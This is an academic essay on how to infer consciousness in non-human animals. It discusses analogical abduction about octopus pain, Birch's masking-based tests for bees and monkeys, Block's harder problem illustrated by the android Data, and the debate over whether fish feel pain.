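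Birch is right that Tye needs more than Newton's rule, but that doesn't mean he needs a complete theory. Mckilliam gives the example of a car whose fuel gauge has been stuck on empty for months. Learning that the gauge is stuck is an *undercutting* defeater, which breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. The tank might still be empty. A driver can understand this without knowing how the engine works, as long as she knows how a gauge normally depends on the fuel in the tank. Klein was unsure whether Tye's defeaters are supposed to make us agnostic or make us deny that the animal is conscious. An undercutting defeater makes us agnostic. If we learned that the worm's avoidance works completely differently from ours, we should stop treating it as evidence of pain, but we would not have shown that the worm feels nothing.

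### The extrapolator's circle and the problem of difference

Extending a finding from one population to another is a problem in many sciences. Aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, causes cancer in rats, and researchers wanted to know whether it does so in humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel used this case to discuss two difficulties that Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had raised about animal experiments. Russo (2009) explains both in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book. The *extrapolator's circle* is that we seem to need to know how aflatoxin affects humans before we can say that rats are a suitable model, but if we knew that, we wouldn't need the rats. The *problem of difference* is that the two species are bound to differ in ways that might matter, and rats and humans do metabolise aflatoxin differently.

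Steel's solution is to trace the process in rats and then compare it with the human process at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If they match at those stages, the researcher can extend the conclusion without studying every stage in humans. This is harder with consciousness, because nobody can observe the final stage in an animal. Negro and Mudrik therefore ask how much an argument of this form can help.

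They think that inference to the best explanation is still circular. For example, someone might argue that pain would explain why Crook's injured octopuses avoided a chamber. But everything we know about what pain explains comes from humans, so applying it to octopuses assumes that the human explanation holds for them too, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. This form of inference does handle differences better, because a good explanation of human pain would show which features are relevant, and we could ignore differences in the rest. Negro and Mudrik doubt that any current theory can do this, but they blame the theories, not the form of argument.

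In their view, the argument from analogy avoids the circle because it infers octopus consciousness from observed similarities, without first assuming that a human explanation applies. But it does not solve the problem of difference, because it does not explain why the differences between octopuses and humans don't matter. Similarly, a nutrition programme that worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, partly by teaching mothers about nutrition, did not succeed in Bangladesh, where families divided responsibility for children's food differently. A longer list of similarities between the two places would not have revealed that this difference mattered.

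Defenders of analogy often reply that consciousness is a natural kind. Someone who has seen a hen's egg break needn't drop a gull's egg to know that it would break too, since an egg's fragility depends on what eggs are made of. Likewise, a single human case might be enough to support conclusions about non-human minds. But defenders must show that consciousness and behaviour go together in humans because consciousness is a natural kind, and not by accident. They could argue that this hypothesis is simpler or fits better with what we know about evolution. Negro and Mudrik point out that these are the standards of inference to the best explanation, the rival method, so the argument from analogy depends on that method.

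Their contrast seems a little overstated. To project consciousness onto an octopus, we also have to assume that the human correlation holds for octopuses. Analogy at least offers the similarity as a reason to assume this, but how good a reason it is depends on how relevant the similarity is.

### Analogical abduction about an octopus

Negro and Mudrik's solution is to combine the two arguments in what they call *analogical abduction*. For Crook's octopuses, it would go like this:

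1. Humans who suffer an injury in a particular place often avoid it afterwards, even if they used to like it.
2. The octopuses avoided a chamber they had preferred before Crook injected them and confined them there.
3. The two patterns of behaviour are relevantly similar.
4. We have good models that explain the human pattern by the pain of the injury.
5. The hypothesis that the octopuses felt pain, which the similarity suggests, would explain their aversion in the same way.
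6. This hypothesis is better than any other.
7. So the octopuses probably felt pain.

The similarity is supposed to avoid the circularity by giving us a reason to consider pain in octopuses without assuming they feel it. The human model in the fourth premise is supposed to deal with the problem of difference by showing which similarities matter. The model need not be a complete theory of consciousness, but it has to explain the behaviour and not merely record that pain and avoidance occur together.

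Anatomical evidence requires a different version, because pain does not cause the nerve pathways that produce it. Negro and Mudrik use Peter Lipton's example of someone who notices how cold it is outside and infers that the car won't start, since the cold would explain the failure. Similarly, a recurrent processing theorist who finds the right kind of feedback in an octopus's brain could infer that the octopus is conscious, because the feedback would explain its consciousness.

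The sixth premise is the hardest to defend. The obvious rival hypothesis is that injury taught the octopuses to avoid the chamber without their feeling anything, and the experiments on rat spinal cords suggest that some learning of this general kind needs no brain. Anyone who thinks the octopuses felt pain has to show that their aversion is more like human aversion than like the learning in the spinal cords.

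### Matching structures

Negro and Mudrik's standard for such comparisons comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure mapping*. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a case where the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. For example, people often think of electric current as being like flowing water, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though a wire is not much like a river. Negro and Mudrik propose that we can attribute consciousness to a system if its observable features have the same structure as the features that go with consciousness in humans, regardless of other differences.

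The octopus case might look like this:

| | Human | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | injury in a room | acid in an arm, then confinement in a chamber |
| Immediate effect | a state that feels painful | a state that may or may not feel painful |
| Learning | links that state with the room | links that state with the chamber |
| Later choice | avoids a room she liked | avoids a chamber it preferred |

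An octopus's arm is nothing like a human arm, but the comparison still holds because each row leads to the next in the same way in both columns. However, the table is so broad that the nematode might fit it almost as well, since it also learns to avoid things. To include the octopus and exclude the worm, we would need to add relations, such as the way people in pain weigh escape against their other aims, and decide how many of them an animal must match.

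Structural similarity comes in degrees, and Negro and Mudrik admit that they do not know how much is enough. They also admit that analogical abductions about animals are currently weak, meaning that they justify taking a hypothesis seriously but not accepting it. The evidence about the octopus already suggested the hypothesis that it feels pain, so they think something more is needed to confirm it. Similarly, Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known about the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he then tried to show that it explained a large number of facts. Repeated rounds of evidence might strengthen the case for octopus pain too, though Negro and Mudrik are unsure whether this would ever make it strong or only less weak. They think weak support can still be enough for a decision about protecting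 animals from harm.

### Does consciousness explain the behaviour or accompany the explanation?

The argument about octopuses treated pain as an explanation of their aversion. Mckilliam thinks this misdescribes how we infer experiences in others. When we see a wet street, we infer that it rained because rain would explain the wetness. But suppose you bite into a chilli, find it hot, and infer that the other chillies on the bush are hot too. Their heat does not explain why they grow on the same bush. You infer it because capsaicin explains the first chilli's heat, and fruit from the same plant, grown in the same conditions, should contain similar amounts of it. Mckilliam reserves the name "analogical abduction" for inferences like this, where the conclusion follows from an explanation but does not itself explain the evidence. He thinks most inferences about consciousness are of this kind.

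Tye's reasoning moves between the two. When he sees an injured cyclist groaning in the road, he infers pain because it best explains the behaviour. He also considers whether other people might have "ersatz pain", a state that does everything pain does but feels like nothing. He rejects this as a worse explanation than the hypothesis that other people feel pain as he does. But ersatz pain would produce exactly the same groans. It is a worse hypothesis because it treats other people as different from him for no reason, which is as odd as expecting the next chilli to be mild.

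Mckilliam asks us to imagine an intelligent being that had no experiences. If it studied an octopus, it might posit damage detectors, memories and preferences to explain why the octopus avoids certain things. It would then have no reason to add that any of these states felt like something. We have a reason, because we know that such states feel like something in us. Pain could still affect behavior on this view, because if pain is a brain state, it causes whatever that brain state causes. Mckilliam allows that the being might posit experience to explain why people say they find consciousness puzzling, but octopuses don't make such statements.

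If Mckilliam is right, we don't have to show that felt pain explains the octopus's aversion better than every unconscious alternative, which helps because a critic can always propose another one. We do need to know whether the aversion comes from the same kind of process that is painful in humans. Similarly, if the chillies you have tasted from a bush were hot, you would expect the next one to be hot too, unless you learned that it came from a different variety grafted onto the bush. We don't yet know whether the process behind the octopus's aversion is of the same kind as ours.

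### Where the ranking goes

Neither version of analogical abduction removes the need to decide which similarities matter. Negro and Mudrik derive the third premise, that the similarities are relevant, from the first two. But the first two only describe what humans and octopuses do, and Goodman's objection applies to those descriptions as to any others. The relevance has to come from the fourth premise, the model of how pain leads to avoidance in humans, so the ranking of similarities now depends on that model.

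Such a model requires much less than a ranking of all the systems in a mind. A researcher who wants to know whether octopuses feel pain needs to know how pain and learned avoidance are connected in humans. She doesn't need to decide how much broadcast matters relative to self-monitoring in general, just as Schaumann didn't need a general measure of similarity between drugs. Some features are easy to exclude even without a detailed model. Mckilliam, for example, is 183 centimetres tall and lives in Melbourne, and he says it would be odd to suppose that his consciousness depended on either fact.

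When models of the human case disagree, it is again unclear which resemblances are evidence of consciousness. On one model, an injury might hurt whenever the brain evaluates it as bad, while another might also require the person to be monitoring her own states. An octopus that evaluated harm but did not monitor itself would fully match the first model and only partly match the second. Structure mapping cannot settle which model is right, because it doesn't specify which relations belong to the structure. Ordinary cases of human pain don't help much either, since healthy adults usually both evaluate harm and monitor themselves. Masking experiments might be more useful, because they could show which abilities people lose when they no longer perceive a stimulus consciously.

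## Can experiments find the abilities that matter without a full theory?

Birch thinks the study of animal consciousness should start from masking experiments in humans. His *theory-light* approach doesn't specify what is sufficient for consciousness, so it avoids the trade-off he finds in full theories. He assumes only the *facilitation hypothesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes it easier to apply a cluster of cognitive abilities to that stimulus. Researchers would identify these abilities in humans and then look for them in other species.

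### What the hypothesis rules out

The facilitation hypothesis says that consciousness helps with certain abilities, which is easier to defend than the claim that they require it. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) cites studies reporting that people can do arithmetic and process meaning using stimuli they do not consciously perceive. Each such finding, if it holds up, refutes the claim that the ability requires consciousness. To refute the facilitation hypothesis, experiments would have to show that unconscious performance is just as fast and reliable as conscious performance across a whole range of abilities.

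Birch argues that every popular theory of consciousness is compatible with the hypothesis. Workspace theorists and midbrain theorists will disagree about which abilities belong to the cluster, but both can accept that it exists. The hypothesis does rule out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition, which Birch rejects mainly because people can report what they perceive consciously but not what they perceive unconsciously. It also rules out the view that consciousness makes only accurate report easier. That view is harder to dismiss in advance, and if it were true, experimenters would have no such ability to look for in animals that cannot talk.

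Someone who believes that experience is a by-product of brain activity and has no effects of its own could still accept all the experimental results. She would say that the brain process that produces the experience, not the experience itself, facilitates the abilities. This hardly matters for humans, because the abilities would still be good evidence of the experience that always accompanies the process. To judge whether bees have experience, she would have to extrapolate from humans, as would anyone who believes in qualia.

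### Trace conditioning

The first of Birch's three candidates is a form of classical conditioning. In *delay conditioning*, a tone starts shortly before a puff of air hits the eye and is still sounding when the puff arrives. In *trace conditioning*, the tone stops perhaps a second before the puff. People can learn to blink in time for the puff in both cases.

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, compared how often people blinked at a sound that predicted a puff of air and at one that did not. Afterwards, a questionnaire tested whether participants had noticed which sound came before the puff. Seven of the 14 people in the trace condition had noticed, and only those seven learned to blink at the right sound over 120 trials. In the delay condition, people learned whether or not they had noticed. Clark and Squire (1999), in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*,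 explained the pattern to some groups beforehand and gave others a distracting task to stop them from working it out. According to Birch, people who were kept unaware by the task could still learn in the delay condition but not in the trace condition.

Two other groups have replicated the result for trace conditioning. The result for delay conditioning is less secure. One of those groups failed to replicate it, and *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments with Clark and Squire's procedure in which only aware participants learned, whether the conditioning was trace or delay. Birch replies that trace conditioning can depend on consciousness even if delay conditioning does too. He is right, but his test for animals needs some simpler form of learning that still occurs when stimuli are masked, and delay conditioning is his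 main example.

It is also unclear why awareness helps. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* raises the possibility that people who understand the pattern blink on purpose more often when they hear the tone. If so, the experiments may reveal more about deliberate blinking than about associative learning, and a bee that learns across a gap might be doing something different from what these people do.

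The most serious difficulty is that the unaware participants presumably heard the sounds and only failed to notice how the sounds were related to the puff. The facilitation hypothesis, however, compares conscious and unconscious perception of a stimulus. To test it, researchers have to hide the tone itself, and accounts of the results conflict. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, cite studies in which nobody learned when a mask hid the first stimulus. *Fishnition*, a paper on consciousness in fish, cites evidence that trace conditioning can succeed with a masked stimulus, and even in patients in a vegetative state. Until someone resolves this conflict, trace conditioning is a weaker candidate than its prominence in the debate suggests.

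### Rapid reversal learning

The second candidate does involve hidden stimuli. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, asked 28 people to press a button on the side where a target appeared. An arrow came just before the target. It pointed to the correct side 75% of the time in one block of 100 trials and only 25% of the time in another. Participants did both blocks twice, once with arrows shown for 400 milliseconds and once with arrows replaced by a mask after 33 milliseconds. When tested afterwards, they identified the direction of the 400-millisecond arrows 98% of the time and of the 33-millisecond arrows 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

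Arrows that pointed the wrong way slowed people down, whether or not they were masked. With the long arrows, this effect shrank in the block where the arrows were usually wrong, and the data were about 52 times more likely if the type of block mattered than if it did not. With the short arrows, the effect stayed about the same, and the data were about three times more likely if the type of block did not matter, which is only moderate evidence that no learning took place.

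A second experiment with 28 people measured eye movements and varied how reliable the arrows were, from 50% to 88%. Half the participants saw arrows for 400 milliseconds and relied on them more when they were more reliable. The other half saw masked arrows for about 50 milliseconds and showed no such learning. This time the evidence strongly favored no learning, by a factor of about 22. The masked arrows were not completely hidden, because participants named their direction correctly 65% of the time when asked, and seven of the 14 did better than chance. Travers and colleagues argue that this makes their result more convincing, and they seem to be right, since occasional glimpses of the arrows should have made learning easier.

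It is harder to say that consciousness made the difference, because the facilitation hypothesis requires everything else to be equal, and the arrows that participants consciously saw lasted at least eight times as long as the ones they didn't. Travers and colleagues note that the brain's response to a masked arrow may fade too quickly for learning. A short-lived signal might then explain both the lack of awareness and the lack of learning.

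"Reversal learning" is also too strong a term for what participants did in the first experiment. If they had fully learned the reversed rule, they would have been faster when the arrow pointed away from the target. On average, they only stopped being influenced by it. Bees that switch from a blue flower to a yellow one when the nectar moves show clearer reversal learning, and the experiment doesn't show whether humans need consciousness for that.

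Other experiments suggest that some quick learning is possible without awareness of the cue. Pessiglione and colleagues hid symbols behind a mask, then rewarded people for pressing a button after one symbol and punished them for pressing it after another. People gradually learned when to press. Travers and colleagues suggest that people may have learned because they were conscious of their own responses and of the rewards. They may also have seen more of the symbols than the experimenters thought. *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) found that this kind of learning was associated with being able to tell the cues apart.

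### Learning across the senses

The third candidate is learning to connect information from different senses, such as a smell with a sight. Palmer and Ramsey argued that information from one sense can influence another only if the person consciously perceives it. They used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes which syllable a listener hears. According to Birch, the effect disappeared when flash suppression kept the lips out of awareness.

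Scott and colleagues challenged this in 2018 with results suggesting that people can learn to associate a sound with an image when they are conscious of neither. The sounds were spoken names, and the experimenters excluded anyone who reported hearing a name. Birch considers the evidence inconclusive, objecting that some of the remaining participants may have consciously heard a noise without recognising it as a name.

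The two experiments measure different things. The McGurk effect happens as soon as someone sees the lips and hears the voice, so abolishing it provides no direct evidence about learning a new association. Both results could therefore be correct, since unseen lips might fail to change what people hear even if repeated exposure to hidden pairs slowly builds an association. Birch's hypothesis would still hold if conscious perception made that learning faster or more reliable, but experiments would need to measure the difference.

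None of the three abilities clearly belongs to the cluster yet. The evidence seems strongest for rapid learning about cues, because the researchers hid the cues and checked how well they had hidden them.

### How to mask a stimulus for a bee

Birch thinks that finding the cluster in an animal would not be enough, because a critic could say the animal does unconsciously what humans do consciously. He therefore proposes a further, four-step test.

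1. Find the abilities that masking impairs in humans and some simpler abilities that it leaves intact.
2. Show that the animal has a good part of this cluster.
3. Find a way of presenting a stimulus that stops the animal from using one of the abilities, such as trace conditioning.
4. Check whether the same presentation also stops the other abilities in the cluster, while leaving the simpler ones intact.

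The fourth step is meant to answer the objection that an animal cannot tell us whether the mask worked. If the whole cluster of abilities disappears and nothing else does, the result suggests both that the mask hid the stimulus from consciousness and that those abilities depend on consciousness in this animal.

The following invented results for a bee show what the test could distinguish. The figures are percentages of correct responses, and guessing would give 50%.

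| | Clear stimulus | Masked, outcome 1 | Masked, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Rapid reversal learning | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Cross-modal learning | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay conditioning | 85 | 80 | 50 |
| Learning within one sense | 85 | 80 | 50 |

Birch is looking for outcome 1, which shows that the bee registered the stimulus but could use it only for simpler kinds of learning. In outcome 2, the bee probably failed to register the stimulus at all, so the result is not evidence for or against consciousness.

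Outcome 1 could also occur because masking weakens the signal and harder tasks need a stronger one. A bee without any experiences could then lose all three demanding abilities and keep the two easy ones. Researchers could partly test this by varying how long the stimulus lasts. If trace conditioning failed below 80 milliseconds, reversal learning below 50 and cross-modal learning below 30, the three tasks would seem to have separate requirements. If all three failed at about 50 milliseconds, while delay conditioning continued down to 10, a single bottleneck would be more plausible. Researchers would still need a further argument to show that what passes through the bottleneck is conscious.

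### Monkeys and the hidden star

In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) describe one of the closest attempts so far at such a test. They first showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star flashed at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was clearly visible, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask replaced the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they reported no awareness of the star and did worse than chance, because it drew them towards the wrong chest.

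Rhesus monkeys behaved the same way. They learned the rule with visible stars, but with masked ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and showed no sign of improving over hundreds of trials. A second task, described in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (Gutfreund, 2024), gave a similar result. Monkeys had to look at a target that always appeared on the opposite side from a cue. Compared with having no cue, 400-millisecond cues made them faster and 17-millisecond cues made them slower.

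The monkeys' below-chance performance with the brief star is more informative than merely poor performance would be. If a brief star were only a fainter version of a long one, and both fed the same process, accuracy should have fallen towards 50% but not below it. *Measuring unconscious cognition* makes a similar point about studies of humans: a single source of information cannot push two measures in opposite directions if more information always raises both. The monkeys therefore seem to have at least two ways of responding to the star.

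Whether one of these ways is conscious is a separate question. Gutfreund suggests that a sudden flash attracts attention by reflex and that an animal can override the reflex only when the stimulus is salient enough to enter working memory. That would explain both results without appealing to experience. He also calls the argument circular because it uses human reports to interpret the monkeys' responses, and so assumes that an animal that responds like a human also has experiences like a human's. This second objection is too sweeping, because we can interpret evidence about animals only by comparison with some case in which we know what is conscious. The first is more serious, and Ben-Haim and colleagues allow for it when they say that the monkeys have conscious visual awareness "or a similarly characterized processing mode".

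The study also falls short of Birch's test because it examined only one ability, learning to respond away from a cue, rather than a cluster of abilities. A natural next step would be to test trace conditioning and cross-modal learning in the same monkeys, using the same 17-millisecond presentation.

In monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, experimenters can try to vary awareness without shortening the stimulus by showing the same light in either the intact or the damaged part of the visual field. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys searched with their eyes for a hidden location, and a visual signal appeared when they found it. They stopped searching and looked away when the signal appeared in the intact field, but when it appeared in the damaged field they kept searching nearby, as if unsure that they had found anything. This suggests a difference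 in awareness, but the damage also weakens the neural signal, even if the light is equally bright. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* adds that a monkey's "yes" in a detection task is a decision about how to get a reward, whereas a human's "yes" can be a report of what she experienced.

### What bees can already do

Bees have at least some of the abilities in the cluster. In a study by Szyszka and colleagues that Birch discusses, honeybees learned to associate an odour with sugar that arrived about five seconds later. There was no evidence that they learned the length of the gap, whereas people in the eyeblink experiments had to time their blinks. Boisvert and Sherry found that bumblebees can learn intervals. When a second drop of sugar came 6, 12 or 36 seconds after the first, the bees waited about a third of the interval before they started extending their tongues. But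 the first drop was itself a reward, so this wasn't trace conditioning. The finding makes it more likely that bees could pass a test that requires both abilities, but each ability was shown in a different species.

The evidence for rapid reversal is much better. Bees soon switch colours when an experimenter moves the nectar. Honeybees seem to get worse over a series of reversals while bumblebees improve. But the masked arrows appeared to prevent rapid learning altogether, so Birch thinks any rapid reversal in bees would be worth testing with a mask. Bumblebees can also transfer what they learn from smell to sight. Lawson and colleagues trained them to find sugar at a scent arranged in a cross or a circle, and the bees later preferred visual patterns of the same shape. This ability to match smells to sights may be learned or innate.

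When Birch reviewed this work in 2020, researchers had not tested whether masking affected any of these abilities in bees. Such tests are difficult in practice because much of the evidence involves smells, which experimenters cannot switch off as sharply as images. To see whether the abilities disappear together, they would probably need to test all of them with the same visual stimulus. Birch does not think the existing evidence settles whether bees are conscious, but he sees no reason why the dispute can't be resolved.

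### Unconscious perception and nonconscious animals

Browning and Veit raise a problem about using human experiments to identify conscious animals. They call a process *unconscious* if it happens outside awareness in an individual who has experiences, and *nonconscious* if it happens in an individual who has none. Masking experiments show what humans cannot easily do unconsciously, but researchers want to know what a nonconscious animal could not do, which may be different.

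Even if humans need consciousness for trace conditioning, which involves linking events across a gap in time, it doesn't follow that other animals do. Humans may need it because of how their brains happen to be organised, while an insect may have evolved a nonconscious way of linking the events. Browning and Veit call this the *indicator validity problem*. Researchers would normally validate an indicator by checking that it is present in conscious individuals and absent in nonconscious ones, but they would already need a valid indicator to know which animals are nonconscious.

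Birch's masking step makes the problem smaller. If researchers knew only that bees had the three abilities, they would be using a difference within humans to draw a line between species. Finding that masking also removed the abilities in bees would let them compare a difference within humans with a difference within bees, which is a much closer match. But a nonconscious bee might also have separate modes of processing for weak and strong signals. The indicator would then correctly identify a distinction that both species share, and it would remain uncertain whether that distinction has anything to do with experience in the bee.

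### Revising the list of markers

Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne proposed a method in 2010 that makes even fewer assumptions about what consciousness does. They were interested in patients in a vegetative state and assumed only that consciousness is a natural kind. If it is, researchers can use the signs of consciousness that reliably occur together to correct the unreliable ones. Bayne and Mckilliam have since defended versions of this approach.

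Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, explain how researchers could proceed without a full theory. They would first give several tests to people whom everyone agrees are conscious or unconscious, such as healthy adults who are awake or under anaesthetic, and see which results agree. They would then give the same tests to a less certain group, such as unresponsive patients, and adjust their confidence in each test according to how well it agrees with the rest. They might also revise their conclusions about the first group. They would move on to more distant cases only after these steps. Bayne and colleagues describe the everyday judgements that researchers start from as "open to revision following discoveries about the underlying natural kind".

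The iterative method differs from simply trusting a checklist because researchers can revise their trust in each test. Liz Irvine rejects a popular test, in which an animal weighs food against an unpleasant stimulus, because the nematode worm passes it and she thinks the worm is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik object that this assumes what the test was supposed to find out. On the iterative method, researchers would see whether the worm also passes other tests. If it passes only this one, and the same test keeps disagreeing with the others in other cases, they have a reason to trust the test less that doesn't depend on whether they already think worms are conscious.

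Agreement between tests can mislead, however, because it shows only that they respond to something in common. Patients sometimes provide an independent check. In one test, doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the resulting activity is. According to Negro and Mudrik, this measure is very good at predicting which patients will recover consciousness. Patients who recover can talk, but an octopus can never confirm a result this way. The tests also become harder to use as species become more distant from humans. The magnetic pulse might work with other mammals, but a test that looks for a particular human brain response cannot be given to a bee. If neighbouring groups in the sequence have few tests in common, researchers have little basis for applying corrections from one group to the next.

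Irvine has also questioned whether consciousness is a single kind, arguing that different ways of measuring it pick out different phenomena. The iterative method could provide evidence for this. Suppose tests of learning agreed with each other, as did tests of emotional response, but the two groups often disagreed. Researchers would then have two clusters of markers, and they would need a reason beyond the test results to decide which, if either, indicates experience.

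Shevlin modifies Birch's approach to give theories a larger role. In his version, which he calls the modest theoretical approach, theories and behavioural evidence should correct each other. Researchers use a theory to choose which abilities to look for, and the results help them judge how much human detail the theory should include. Suppose crows had the whole cluster and lost it under masking, but could not understand other minds. A workspace theorist would then have a reason to doubt that consciousness requires broadcast to a system for understanding other minds. In the earlier example of animals D and E, she could lower her credence of 0.25 in that requirement.

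Researchers might eventually also use the cluster to identify the core broadcast mechanism that Birch hopes for, if every species with the cluster had that mechanism and it explained why the abilities go together. Evidence for the mechanism would then not come only from people who can talk. A sceptic can still refuse to treat the cluster as evidence of consciousness in crows, but then the cluster can't be used to correct the theory either. Shevlin's proposal requires some initial trust in the markers, but not so much that a well-supported theory could never outweigh them.

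### How much of the cluster is enough?

Birch says that one or two abilities would be only weak evidence of consciousness and that a larger, more varied group would be stronger evidence. He does not say how many would be enough, and an exact number would be hard to justify. Animals will always lack verbal report, the ability most clearly linked to consciousness in humans. An animal that lacks the other abilities might still be conscious, since Birch presents them as evidence and not as requirements.

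How strongly the abilities support consciousness also depends on why they occur together. Suppose a biologist initially gives a species a 10% chance of being conscious, and thinks each of Birch's three abilities is three times as likely in a conscious species as in a nonconscious one. If the abilities occur independently within each group, finding all three multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the probability to 75%. Now suppose that any species with one of the abilities has the other two, whether or not it is conscious, perhaps because all three need a good working memory. Finding the second and third abilities then adds no evidence, and the probability rises only to 25%.

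A strong correlation between the abilities across species suggests that they have a common cause, but that cause could be consciousness, working memory or something else. This complicates Birch's claim that the case for consciousness is stronger when the abilities reliably occur together. If the cause is working memory, finding all three abilities may be little better evidence of consciousness than finding one. Trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning seem especially likely to overlap, because both require an animal to keep track of which events follow which.

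Masking could help to show whether an ability depends on awareness or on a strong signal or good memory, but only if experimenters can change awareness in humans while keeping signal strength and memory demands constant. An ability that still depended on awareness under those conditions would be stronger evidence of consciousness in an animal than one that needs a strong signal or a good memory. Without such experiments, adding more abilities to the list might add little to the evidence.

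## Must the underlying mechanisms match, and how closely?

Suppose an octopus had all three abilities on Birch's list and lost them together when experimenters masked a stimulus. Its brain would still be very different from ours, and theorists disagree about whether that matters. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) contrasts functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, with physicalists, who identify it with whatever plays that role. Papineau thought our concept of consciousness leaves this choice open. Block thinks that there is a fact about whether a being like the octopus is conscious, but that we have no idea how to discover it.

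### Block's harder problem

The "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why a particular brain process feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, describes a further problem, which concerns other minds. His example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data's mental states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, so that damage makes him moan, for instance. But Data's brain consists of silicon chips and has nothing in common with the workings of ours that a toaster doesn't also have. The argument has four steps:

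1. We have no reason to think that such a being is impossible.
2. The fact that it functions as we do is a reason to think it is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel that reason.
3. A fundamentally different physical make-up is not, on its own, sufficient grounds for believing that it isn't conscious.
4. We cannot even conceive of what would be sufficient grounds for believing either that it is conscious or that it isn't.

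To illustrate the second step, Block imagines another android, in which the kind of state that regulates the pituitary gland in humans plays the role of pain. That regulation involves no experience in us, so discovering this would weaken the case that the android feels pain, even though it behaves exactly as if it does. Block stipulates that Data contains nothing like this.

One could object, following Newton's rule, that the same effects should have the same causes. Block replies with the example of two computers that do the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid. The fluid helps produce the second computer's behaviour, but nobody would infer that the first one contains fluid. Similarly, experience could affect our behaviour while something else produces the same behaviour in a being without experience.

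Finding laws of consciousness would not obviously help. In humans, perceived brightness is proportional to the light's energy raised to a fixed power, and the other senses follow similar laws with different exponents. If Data did not follow these laws, that might mean he was not conscious, or only that the laws describe human neurons. To tell which, we would already need to know whether Data was conscious. Block says the octopus raises a more complicated version of the same problem, because it differs from us in function as well as physical make-up.

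The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that physical similarity counts for more than functional similarity. We are confident that babies have experiences even though they function very differently from adults, but a robot that behaved just like a baby would give us little reason to think it was conscious. Block agrees that physical similarity explains much of our confidence in other minds, but denies that a lack of it shows a lack of consciousness. McLaughlin's robot seems to be weak evidence against Block's view, because babies don't do very much, and a robot could match one without having most of the abilities that make Data a plausible candidate for consciousness.

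### Fish, frogs and the missing cortex

The same disagreement arises over whether fish feel pain. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, argues from the principle that structure determines function. He says that across vertebrates, smell depends on the same structures in the olfactory bulbs, and turning towards something visible depends on a layered region of the midbrain. He identifies the structural features of the human brain region directly responsible for feeling pain, and concludes that fish lack them.

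Michel, in *Fish and Microchips*, calls this the "no cortex, no cry" argument, borrowing the name from a commentary on Key's paper. He cites evidence that activity in parts of the human cortex tracks how intense a pain feels, not just how strong the stimulus is. But fish behave as though they feel pain. After an injection of a harmful chemical, they will leave an interesting tank for a bare one that has a painkiller in the water. After being hooked, they can also avoid the place where it happened for months.

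People who argue that fish feel pain often reply that pain is *multiply realisable*, meaning that it can have different physical bases in different species. Michel found some version of this reply in eight of the forty commentaries on Key's paper. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, compares pain to vision, which is good in many vertebrates and invertebrates even though their nervous systems are completely different. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, describe the more general argument that mental processes cannot be identical to brain processes, because very different physical systems can have the same mental processes.

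The comparison with vision is of limited help. Researchers can show that an octopus sees well by testing what it can do with its eyes, just as anyone can show that two very different gadgets are both corkscrews by opening bottles with them. Scientists also define *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli, by its causes and effects. Pain differs from nociception because it hurts, and Michel points out that nobody has yet reduced this feeling to a set of functions. He adds that there is no uncontested example of pain with a different physical basis.

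He also thinks the reply would apply to too many cases. In 1853, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that decapitated frogs could act as if they had a purpose. If an experimenter puts acid on such a frog's thigh, the frog tries to wipe it off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog tries with the stump, seems to hesitate, and uses the other foot. Physiologists argued for half a century about whether these frogs felt anything. If pain can have an unfamiliar basis in fish, perhaps it can have one in a frog's spinal cord, or even in the single-celled paramecium, which backs away from acid.

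Those who argue that fish feel pain therefore need a criterion that includes fish and excludes spinal cords. They could use having a brain as the criterion, but they would have to justify it. Michel argues that to test whether consciousness requires a brain, we would need to know whether anything without a brain is conscious, which is part of what we are trying to find out. He concludes that the evidence cannot settle the dispute and that we should remain agnostic about fish unless we discover that they meet a sufficient condition for consciousness.

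Michel assumes that the criterion must be a necessary condition for consciousness, but a weaker one might be enough. Reports from people with a severed spinal cord suggest, but don't prove, that the cord can make a leg withdraw without pain. So the frog's wiping is poor evidence of pain, whether or not consciousness requires a brain. Researchers can ask whether avoidance in fish works more like this withdrawal reflex or more like human avoidance of pain.

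Shriver questions whether the cortex is necessary for pain even in humans. He argues that certain cortical regions are directly involved in pain at particular times, but that people can still feel pain without them. He cites studies of brain damage in which function seems to have been plastic. He also says nobody has identified a behaviour that these regions make possible in mammals and that fish lack. If both claims are right, the absence of these regions in fish is much weaker evidence against fish pain than Key supposes.

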